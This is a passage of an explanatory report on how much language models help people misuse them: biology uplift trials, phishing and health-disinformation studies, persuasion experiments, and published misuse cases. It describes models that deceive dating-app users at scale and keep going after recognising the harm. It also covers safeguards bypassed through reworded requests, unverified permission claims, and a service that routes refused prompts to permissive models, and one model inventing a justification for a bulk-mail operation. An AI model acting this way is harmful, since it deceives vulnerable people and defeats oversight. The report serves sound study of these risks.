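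The figure is an odds ratio. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the odds ratio is the odds with models divided by the odds without. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, making it roughly three and a half times as high. That is a large gain, but participants with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

The evidence comes from few people. Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and psychology answered the written and multiple-choice questions, switching between working with models and without them. This guards against differences in ability between the groups, but a habit shared by two or three people could noticeably affect the results. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming and longer design tasks, and most of them did only one task, either with models or without.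 Some participants had worked on testing language models before, so although they were novices in biology, they may have had practice getting answers from a chatbot.

Participants also knew whether they had a model, and most of those answering the written questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Someone without a model had little reason to keep working on a hard question. A person with a strong motive might have searched for longer, which would narrow the gap between the two groups.

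The novices who used models beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On a test of practical virology, they scored 28 percent, compared with 22 percent for experts and 5 percent for novices without models. But they had up to an hour and a half for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

The models gave no advantage on one long virology task. Participants scored 53 percent with them and 58 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect the models didn't help because they had given every participant the scientific paper the task was based on. If so, much of the models' benefit on other tasks may have come from helping people find information. But this task is weak evidence for that, because its instructions accidentally left out a required part.

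The models often scored higher alone than when people used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49 percent, while novices using models scored 25 percent. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that some participants were rejecting correct answers. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, on which people using models scored 28 percent and the best model alone scored 21 percent. But a few participants had found that test's questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

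A model's own score can therefore overstate what a beginner will get from it. This gap offers little protection, because a beginner could close some of it just by trusting the model more.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of participants with models had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. This figure is the share of cases in which a language model found no sign of trouble with safeguards in participants' written comments, not a measure based on counting blocked requests. People may have had trouble without writing about it, or their questions may have sounded too much like ordinary biology to trigger a refusal.

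The same method detected mentions of refusals from 25 percent of participants working with models and from 22 percent of those working without them. Ten people worked both ways and could have been recalling earlier tasks, but the 22 percent is still a reason to be wary of the method. When the researchers gave the long virology task directly to four models, two refused most or all of it. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that leading closed models often declined riskier biological tasks or had their answers blocked by filters. The 89.6 percent shows that safeguards seldom hindered these participants, but it does not measure the chance that a dangerous request will succeed.

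### Where the laboratory participants went wrong

A model can supply knowledge but not manual skill. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND published evidence that this explains only part of the difference between the two studies. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the conversations and notebooks of Active Site's participants. They focused on one of the three central tasks, which required some choices at the computer before any work by hand.

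The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly, although some had asked for several options, only a few of which were right. The reanalysis was based instead on what each person used in their last attempt.

| People in the group with models | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Began the task | 60 | 60 |
| Made the right choice | 56 | 33 |
| Also had a workable method | not counted separately | 29 |
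| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

In the original count, 44 people seemed to have had the right plan but failed to carry it out, compared with only 17 in the new count. Another 31 had a plan that could not have worked, however skillfully they carried it out. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of these 31 might also have failed at the practical stage, so the reanalysis cannot show how many would have succeeded with better advice.

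In the transcripts, the models often gave wrong advice and handled poorly worded questions badly. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. The researchers expect a new trial to find more uplift.

If all 60 people had started with a workable plan, and had then succeeded as often as the 29 who had one, roughly 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who arrived at a good plan in 2025 may also have been more capable. It also covers only one task, and the trial's main measure required completing three. The mid-2025 models had also looked impressive on written tests, but looked less so once novices tried to use them. Better answers from newer models are therefore a reason to repeat the trial, but they can't replace it.

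### How much of a barrier is hands-on skill?

Tacit knowledge means skills and judgment that are hard to write down and usually learned through practice. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that skill, more than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person in biology. If they are right, even accurate text from a chatbot can give only limited help.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (SecureBio, October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak object that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together very different abilities. They say people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse would require only the basic skills. As evidence that ordinary people can learn these skills, they cite the 131,500 biology and biomedical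 degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international biological engineering competition each year.

Those students mostly have teachers, though, so their numbers are weak evidence about someone working alone. Active Site's trial is closer to that situation, and 71 of the 76 people with only the internet failed to complete the three central tasks in eight weeks. But the trial also gives Jia and colleagues some support. Its organisers had expected the easiest of those tasks to be hard, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it without one. Novices can evidently teach themselves some practical skills within weeks.

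It is hard to say whether a real attempt would go better or worse. The trial ended after two months and barred participants from studying outside their sessions or asking anyone for help, limits that a determined person would not face. But the participants had a stocked laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project, and some of the work had been simplified for them. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that a novice could set up a laboratory or complete such a project alone.

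The case that hands-on skill is a weak barrier also rests heavily on one organisation. SecureBio staff wrote the essay, took part in the reanalysis and co-wrote the study by Zhang and colleagues, so the three works do not independently confirm one another. Their argument may still be right, and the participant counts in the reanalysis are persuasive on their own.

### Should trials study skilled people instead?

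Another problem is that these trials leave out the many people who already have biological training. The trial co-author writing for METR says Active Site's study directly addressed only one danger, a novice learning practical tasks with a model's help. It did not test whether a model could help a team of experts design something new.

Trained people could get more out of the same imperfect answers, because they can spot mistakes and, as Hong and colleagues point out, ask more precise follow-up questions. But a correct answer may help experts less, since they already know much of it.

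A small proportional improvement for experts could matter more than a large one for novices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model triples a novice's chance of completing a dangerous project from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, and raises an expert's chance from 20 to 30 percent. It would take 50 attempts by novices to add as many expected successes as one attempt by an expert. Which group matters more then depends on how many people in each would try, which a trial cannot measure.

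Trials with experts are harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define when the goal is something new rather than an established procedure. Realistic work on dual-use problems also needs stricter supervision. The METR post argues that researchers should start piloting expert trials now so they have time to improve the methods.

It will be hard for any trial of this kind to keep up with new models. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. The post proposes running a large trial about every six months and quicker written tests in between, using the trials to check whether the written tests are valid. Some models would still be in use for months before anyone knew how much they helped, which is a greater risk with open-weight models because developers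 cannot recall them.

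## How well do models write deceptive text, and does it take a jailbreak?

Language models have been much more successful at writing text that deceives readers than at giving harmful instructions that work in a laboratory. Many of the models researchers tested wrote deceptive text without a jailbreak.

### A fraudulent message can match an honest one

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) asked several models for phishing emails. Most models refused when the request mentioned phishing, but wrote the email when the request was worded like one for an ordinary email. The researchers concluded that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. For example, some of their phishing emails invited people to join a research project, as universities routinely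 do.

A model asked to write such an invitation can't tell whether the user means harm, as in the example of the nurse and the poisoner, but here it doesn't have the option of giving a vaguer answer.

A recipient's email system can use the sender's address as well as the subject and text to detect phishing. When Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet all three, it flagged 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. With only 18 legitimate emails, however, a detector that wrongly flags 15 percent of legitimate mail would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none. Scammers can also run the same models on their drafts and revise them until they pass.

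Other deceptive text makes claims that are false no matter who sends them, such as that sunscreen causes cancer. A model has a much better chance of detecting this kind of deception because the falsehood is in the text itself, but models have often written such claims on request.

### Phishing emails to students

Heiding and colleagues then tested their emails on 101 people, mostly students and others connected with universities. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but did not know that the study was about phishing. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of about 25.

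One group got an ordinary spam email, lightly adapted for a university audience. Another got a single email that human experts wrote for the whole group. For the other two groups, a program built on language models searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote a personalized email. In one of these two groups, a researcher could correct the program's work before the email went out.

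| Email | Share of recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by the program | 54% |
| Written by the program, with human corrections | 56% |

With about 25 people in a group, each of the higher figures has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points, so the program may have been noticeably better or worse than the experts. Chance is unlikely to explain its lead over the spam, but the spam was a weak baseline. The researchers started with junk from their own inboxes and toned it down until email programs stopped blocking it.

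The program's advantage over the spam may have come largely from the personal details in its emails. Among participants who explained their reaction, about 40 percent of those who got the program's emails said the personal details made them more trusting, compared with about 20 percent of those who got the experts' email. The models never refused to collect those details.

### Phishing emails to older people

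*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) describes a 2025 test that Heiding and Lermen worked on with Reuters journalists, involving 108 older volunteers in California. Reporters used chatbots to write several dozen phishing emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to fool people. Each volunteer received one to three of them, and 12 volunteers (11 percent) clicked a link.

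Carrier Management (2025), which reprinted the Reuters investigation, compares this result with a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients' test emails fooled their employees 5.8 percent of the time. But the 11 percent is a share of people, while Proofpoint's figure is a share of emails. By Proofpoint's measure, 12 of 268 emails worked, or 4.5 percent, so the chatbots' emails did no better than ordinary test emails. The two audiences were very different, though, and the older volunteers may have been wary because they knew they were in a study about emails. The test also had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows only that chatbot emails can fool some older people.

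The test is also too small to rank the chatbots. Emails from Meta AI drew eight of the twelve clicks and those from ChatGPT and DeepSeek drew none, but the test used only nine messages, so one attractive offer could account for much of the difference.

Heiding and Lermen separately sent six models 240 requests for deceptive messages, divided into four categories. Claude and GPT-5 helped least. Each of the other four models complied with at least 70 percent of the requests in at least one category. The requests in one category did not mention a criminal purpose, so a model that answered them was simply complying.

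Reuters asked six chatbots for phishing emails. When reporters made the fraudulent purpose plain, five mostly refused, while Grok wrote an email with a warning not to use it. Flimsy excuses or a little persistence overcame the refusals of the other five. The same request could also get a refusal in one session and an email in another a few minutes later. Getting a phishing email therefore sometimes required a very easy jailbreak.

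### False health information

In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025), researchers used system-level instructions to turn five models into chatbots that misinform people about health. These are standing instructions that a business can give a model and its customers normally do not see. The researchers told the models to answer health questions wrongly but convincingly, then asked each one ten questions twice.

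*It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (Cyprus Mail, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta each gave false information in all 20 answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20. The answers included fake citations attributed to real medical journals. The researchers had to reconfigure the models to get these answers, but they did it only with written instructions. The victim in such a scheme is the person asking the questions, who has done nothing to cause the false answers.

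Ordinary users usually cannot set these instructions in a finished product. To find out what they could get, Modi, Alex and colleagues submitted 90 requests for false health claims to each of six public chatbots in November 2025 (*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, 2026). A third of the requests were direct, and the rest disguised their purpose in one of two simple ways.

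| Chatbot | False answers to direct requests | False answers to disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| ChatGPT | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Gemini | 0 of 30 | 58 of 60 |
| Copilot | 14 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| Grok | 19 of 30 | 35 of 60 |
| Meta AI | 14 of 30 | 52 of 60 |

Gemini would have looked perfectly safe in a test that used only direct requests. Copilot, Grok and Meta AI often complied with direct requests, without a jailbreak. Copilot had refused every direct request in a similar test in 2023, so its safeguards had become worse. Copilot ran on GPT-5 and ChatGPT on the closely related GPT-5.1, which suggests that much of the gap between them came from how the two companies had set up their products.

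The scores of zero are impressive but may slightly overstate how safe the models are. Modi and colleagues did not count an answer as disinformation if it carried a clear disclaimer, which anyone spreading the text could delete. Heiding and Lermen counted such answers as failures. Each request also got only one attempt. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* allowed up to four attempts at each piece of medical disinformation. Copilot, then running a version of GPT-4o, produced 35 of the 50 pieces, and two DeepSeek models produced nearly all of them.

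These studies measured what the models wrote, and did not ask whether patients would believe it.

### Invented news

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London showed model-written falsehoods to readers. For *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024), Williams, Chan and colleagues asked 13 models for material that could serve a campaign of election lies in Britain, including news articles, social media profiles, posts and replies. Most models complied immediately. Only three explicitly refused more than a tenth of the requests in either of the study's two scenarios, and models that refused tended to turn down some harmless election questions as well.

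The researchers then asked 2,340 people to sort a mixture of one model's items and human-written items. For nine of the 13 models, readers took more than half of the model's items for human work. Llama 3 had the highest figure, 62 percent, and readers judged its items to be human more often than they did the human-written items. The weakest models were GPT-2 and T5, both from 2019.

Text that passes for human is useful to someone running fake accounts, but readers can think a person wrote a story and still not believe it. Williams and colleagues summarise earlier experiments on belief, which gave mixed results. In one, 697 people were slightly worse at spotting false tweets written by GPT-3 than those written by humans. In another, readers judged fake news written by AI to be less accurate than fake news written by people.

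### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence about belief, from four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. A fact-checking program rated 91 percent of the theories false.

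Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference when researchers asked it to argue for a theory, because the ordinary model also did as they asked. In one experiment, a version retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards raised belief in the theory by an average of 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. In another, the ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Both versions tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of conversations.

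Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, also mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. But GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21 percent of conversations and more often argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points.

Claude's result is surprising after its perfect score on health, but the two tests covered different subjects and used different models. The health test used Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the public website, while Costello and colleagues gave the models their own instructions. Evidently, one of a company's models may refuse one kind of falsehood while another writes a different kind.

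When the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the share of its main factual claims that were false fell from 23 to 6 percent, and belief rose by only 4.6 points. Some of the effect remained because the model could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. The instruction also doesn't protect people from someone who wants to deceive them, because that person would leave it out.

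After the conversation, a chatbot told participants that they had been misled and rebutted the false claims, and their belief in the theory fell below its starting level. Most of the models also did not make people much more willing to post in favour of the theory. Outside an experiment, though, people who are deceived rarely get a quick, thorough correction from the source that misled them.

### Persuasion without deception

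Most research on AI and politics measures persuasion, which means changing what someone thinks or does. Persuasion can be open and truthful, so a large effect in these studies does not mean that a model deceived anyone. Deception can also happen without any argument, as when someone clicks a link because a message looks familiar.

The largest of them is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 people in Britain talked with one of 19 models about political issues. The models argued for a position the researchers had chosen, and people rated their agreement with it before and after. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinion 41 percent more than a message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent.

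Models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with facts, or with claims that looked like facts. Telling them to focus on information raised the average persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 percentage points, but it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With that instruction, 62 percent of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Across the whole study, 81 percent of claims were accurate.

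The models do not seem to have persuaded people by lying to them. In another part of the experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to have been mostly a by-product of producing so many claims.

Lies add little to an argument about taxes, because there is true evidence for either side. They probably add more to an argument for a false conspiracy theory, because there is much less true evidence for it. This may be why an instruction to be accurate weakened the arguments for conspiracy theories so much.

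Personal details also mattered less than they had in phishing. Tailoring the argument to someone's views and background added less than one percentage point. Such details may do more to make a stranger's email seem relevant than to make an argument convincing.

The same study gives some reason to worry about models outside developers' control. The researchers trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies. With this selection, a small open-weight model that could run on a laptop became as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

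### Models against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with competitive debaters and professional persuaders. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more.

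The models' advantage came from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

People were poor at noticing errors. They were about as likely to think their partner had made things up when few of the claims in a conversation were false as when many were. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones, so a dishonest persuader loses little by being careless with facts, even if lying brings no advantage.

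In another experiment, people talked with either a model or a professional fundraiser and could then give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the model raised donations by 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. The money was real, but participants had only just received it, and people give away a windfall more easily than savings.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

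Much of the effect wears off. In a follow-up with the debate study's participants five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Nearly all these participants were paid to have a conversation about an issue. In ordinary use, a chatbot with a hidden purpose can't pursue it until the subject comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot to test how much difference this makes. For eight weeks, it argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The deception was the chatbot's hidden purpose, whether or not its arguments were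 true.

The other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to these groups. On a question about a monthly payment of $1,500, eight weeks of hidden argument moved support by 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point change could be due to chance, though a more sensitive measure based on three questions detected a small effect.

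The chatbot often failed to make its hidden arguments. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economic topics. Those who did see one usually got a few sentences in text about something else. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received the message was about twice the average effect, but still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

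The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. The hidden effect was about three times its average size among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the previous 24 hours, although these people were not randomly selected.

Users also rated the persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The researchers had told their chatbot to be restrained. A less cautious company might persuade users more, at least for a while, but its users would be more likely to notice. The researchers also point out that even a small shift could matter in a close election.

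### Does cheap text change the scale of deception?

The case that it does rests on cost. When Heiding and colleagues researched and wrote personal phishing emails by hand, each took about 34 minutes. Their program did the same work for about four cents. For a swindler,

expected profit per message = (chance that it works × money gained) − cost of the message.

Suppose that a victim loses $500 and that labour costs $15 an hour, both invented figures. A message that takes 34 minutes to write costs $8.50, so the swindler breaks even if one message in 59 works. If a message costs four cents, one in 12,500 is enough. Fraud can then be profitable even if nearly everybody ignores it, and swindlers can profitably target people who weren't worth half an hour of their time.

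Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable with large audiences. It saves less when the targets have a lot in common, since the experts' single email worked about as well on its 25 recipients as the program's individual ones did. Language models have made personalized text cheap, whereas generic spam was nearly free long before them.

Models also remove some obstacles to deception. Heiding and Lermen point out that swindlers can use them to write fluently in languages they do not speak, and to vary every message so that it gets past filters looking for known wording. Propaganda has also required a lot of labour. Williams and colleagues cite a Russian operation around the 2016 US election that employed 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height.

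Language models may not change deception greatly, because writing was only one of the obstacles. A message still has to get past spam filters or come from an account that people follow, and then somebody has to read it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) argue that for mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. The conversations in their study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people would volunteer for that. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

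These limits constrain propaganda much more than fraud. A campaign to change an election needs the attention of many people, most of whom aren't interested, and cheaper text does little to get it. A scammer who pays four cents a message can succeed without reaching that many interested readers.

The victim's attention is hardly a limit in frauds that build a friendship or romance over weeks, because the victim wants to keep talking. No experiment described here tested a deception that long, and the persuasion studies suggest that models do best in long conversations.

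## What do people who misuse models do in practice?

Records of real misuse include romance frauds that last too long to study in an experiment. These records come mainly from security researchers who recover offenders' chat logs and from AI companies that describe accounts they have banned. In most published cases, people used models to do work, such as writing software, posts and messages, rather than to learn how to commit a crime.

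### Logs from careless offenders

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep a log of the user's prompts on the user's computer. Some offenders exposed their logs online by mistake, and Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, collected and analyzed them. Its analysis, *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, August 2026), describes three kinds of work. Some offenders had models write malicious software, and some used them to run criminal operations on a larger scale. Many others used them to search software for security flaws, including flaws that companies pay people to report, so some of the activity in the logs may have been legal.

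One offender built a chatbot to swindle cryptocurrency users, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. Another, whom Talos judged to be a novice or intermediate programmer, used AI to build a system that stole login details automatically. It scanned 9,180 computers and took data from 54, or about 0.6 percent. As with cheap phishing emails, a success rate this low can still be profitable. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls* describes an inexperienced offender who had a model write tools for flooding websites with traffic and eventually controlled nearly 2,000 televisions. The model's replies included no objections until it had supplied the basic functions.

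Biasini found that the models' safeguards gave little protection and that offenders mostly just told the model they had permission, without using any sophisticated tricks. In one bulk-mail operation, a model first described the work as close to phishing, then stopped objecting after a single unverified claim. It also added a justification that the operator had not offered and that was inconsistent with the names of the operator's own files.

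A false assurance that gets a model to comply is still a jailbreak. But security staff honestly make many of the same requests, so, as with the nurse and the poisoner, the request alone may not reveal the user's intent. The bulk-mail model's compliance was less excusable because its context contained evidence against the claim.

### Do models make up for a lack of skill?

Biasini concludes that an offender's existing skill largely determined what AI could do for them. Novices produced working tools that they could not improve, while experts built far more sophisticated ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) seems to draw the opposite lesson, arguing that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools that used to separate state-backed hackers from individuals.

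Biasini and Anthropic could both be right. Biasini compares novices with experts when both have AI, while Anthropic compares what one person can do now with what the same work required a year ago. AI could make everybody more productive and still help experts most. Neither source has a comparison group working without AI, so neither can measure uplift.

Google's evidence has the same limitation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), also from September, covers a criminal group known as TeamPCP. The group used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. But TeamPCP had also written its own malicious software and attacked several major software libraries, so its members were not beginners.

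### Fraud by conversation

The largest fraud in Anthropic's report involved more than 20 dating apps. A China-based company used Claude both to build the apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Users got a limited number of messages and had to pay for more.

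Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. A person sending one message every 30 seconds for eight hours would send 960, so it would take about 175 people to send as many. The company also hired some real people, roughly one for every three AI personas on the apps. They made the video calls and social media connections that Claude could not, which helped persuade suspicious users that the service was real.

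The company's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation revealed how the company made money. Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but continued anyway, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Missing information therefore explains most but not all of the failure.

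Anthropic did not report how much the users spent. The case shows that a model can keep up a deception with thousands of people at once, which the experiments on phishing and persuasion did not test. It is unclear how well the model deceived them by itself, because the real workers also helped make the apps convincing, and the company's software tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

Other scammers have used models to improve existing operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use models to work more efficiently and make fewer errors. In May 2026, Trend Micro uncovered a cryptocurrency fraud that had begun in 2021 as a largely manual operation. According to Security Boulevard's *Jailbroken Gemini AI Model Supercharged Russian-Speaker’s Fraud Campaign* (2026), the offender later used a jailbroken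 version of Gemini to write posts for a Telegram channel and another AI service to run a chatbot that imitated a financial terminal.

That offender did use a jailbreak to produce deceptive text, though given how readily many models write it, he may not have needed one.

### Influence operations seldom found an audience

Anthropic also describes nine influence operations, which are attempts to shape what people believe while hiding who is behind them. Their reach varied, as five of them show.

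| Who ran it | What Claude wrote | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| A French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Little engagement from real readers |
| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories, meant for online video | Videos on several channels, but no evidence of a wider audience |
| A marketer in Kenya | Political posts in batches of 50 | No real audience found |
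| A Russian speaker in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, briefings and posts | Daily FM broadcasts, repeated by local news outlets |
| People working for Russian state media | Articles, captions and voiceover scripts | From a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to a live broadcast |

The two Russian operations reached people because they already had radio stations, news channels and editors. The French agency had far more text but few readers. It also switched political sides depending on who was paying, and rewrote the same news story with opposite slants for different audiences. Its results fit Hackenburg and colleagues' point that reach is important in mass persuasion.

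Another explanation Anthropic offers is that it often stopped operations before they could build an audience, which probably accounts for some of the failures. But the French network was publishing by September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from that December onwards, so the network had nearly three months or more to find readers.

Anthropic rates the reach of operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories and measures how far material spreads beyond where it started, not whether people believe it. Of the eight operations it rated, one was in the lowest category, three in the second, three in the third and one in the fourth. The Bangladeshi operation was in the third category because its videos appeared on several platforms, even though Anthropic found no sign that they had spread beyond the accounts that posted them.

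SecurityWeek reports that a China-linked group, which Google calls Ravine Castle, used Gemini to write political propaganda and support its hacking. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, includes case studies of romance scams and several covert influence operations. OpenAI says offenders typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

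### Ordinary work for a bad purpose

The Kenyan marketer used the same procedure to write posts for shops. Turning a list of talking points into 50 cheerful messages is routine marketing, but the political version was deceptive because the messages falsely appeared to come from 50 independent citizens. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods despite European trade controls. Most of the requests were for tasks such as supplier searches and price inquiries, which Anthropic says look mundane one at a time.

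Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian who was building tools to spy on people inside Iran. Its safeguards were less consistent when the individual requests looked harmless. A benchmark of openly malicious requests would have measured the 90 percent refusal rate but missed much of what this person obtained.

Refusals sometimes changed an operation without stopping it. The operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, which could have led the security forces to act against them. Claude refused this part of the request, which was the most dangerous, and the operator continued the propaganda but attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

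Safeguards also blocked many requests, though not all, from a group in northern Yemen that was developing guided weapons. Its members already had technical expertise and used Claude in place of human software engineers. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong. The apparent failure is weak evidence about the quality of Claude's help, since a rocket can fail for many reasons. But the group's questions after the launch are a real example of the follow-up that one-reply tests miss.

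### Switching to a more permissive model

When a model refuses a request, some offenders switch to another. Biasini describes one who abandoned a model with safeguards mid-task for an uncensored one, which completed the work without objection.

Anthropic found a more organised version of this in May 2026, when its biology classifier blocked a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The application led investigators to a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic does not operate. The service's developers had set it up to send a competitor's model any requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and the same research could also help make vaccines.

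Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the service, but the operator regained access within days. The developers then changed the service to send biology questions to more permissive models from the start, and tested that prompts Claude would reject never reached it. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers presented the job as a way to reduce over-refusal.

A refusal prevents less misuse when another model that would comply is nearly as capable. Many capable models can write deceptive text, but someone seeking help with advanced biology may get worse help by switching. In one case, a researcher working on bird flu viruses used only Anthropic's weaker models for several weeks because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. Anthropic was assessing its own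 safeguards, but the weaker models' limited ability makes its judgment plausible.

Like legitimate businesses, people who misuse models sometimes choose different models for different jobs, so using several does not necessarily mean that one of them refused. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that offenders may use different models at different stages of their work, and gives a Chinese influence operator as an example. The dating company used Claude for conversation and another model for pictures. OpenAI's 2025 report describes a probably Russian operation that had ChatGPT write instructions for video generators.

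### What the records leave out

Talos could study only people who had exposed their logs, and more careful offenders may behave differently. The logs also come from software used largely by programmers, so they probably underrepresent scammers who write letters in an ordinary chat window. People who gave up after the first refusal would leave little to analyse, which could make safeguards look weaker than they are. Axios quotes Biasini advising companies, "Don't trust model guardrails". The logs support some distrust, but Cisco sells security products and may benefit from that advice.

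AI companies have a different blind spot. Anthropic can see people plan an operation and write its material, but says it loses visibility once the operation is live, so it relies on outside research to learn what happened next. Some of its investigations also began with outside tips, from researchers for the one in the Central African Republic and from OpenAI for the one in Kenya. Google has a wider view because its September report also draws on its subsidiary Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, as CyberInsider explains, though these cover only attacks that somebody noticed.

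Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so readers cannot use them to estimate how often misuse involves a jailbreak, or how often it succeeds. Only one example, a case of copying a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so the examples are also a poor guide to what those models could do for an offender.

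The number of banned accounts is weak evidence of how common misuse is. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If those were half of all accounts misused this way, the total would be 1,664, but if they were one in twenty, it would be 16,640. Nobody outside the company can tell which is closer, and the company may not know either. A rise in bans could also mean better detection rather than more misuse.

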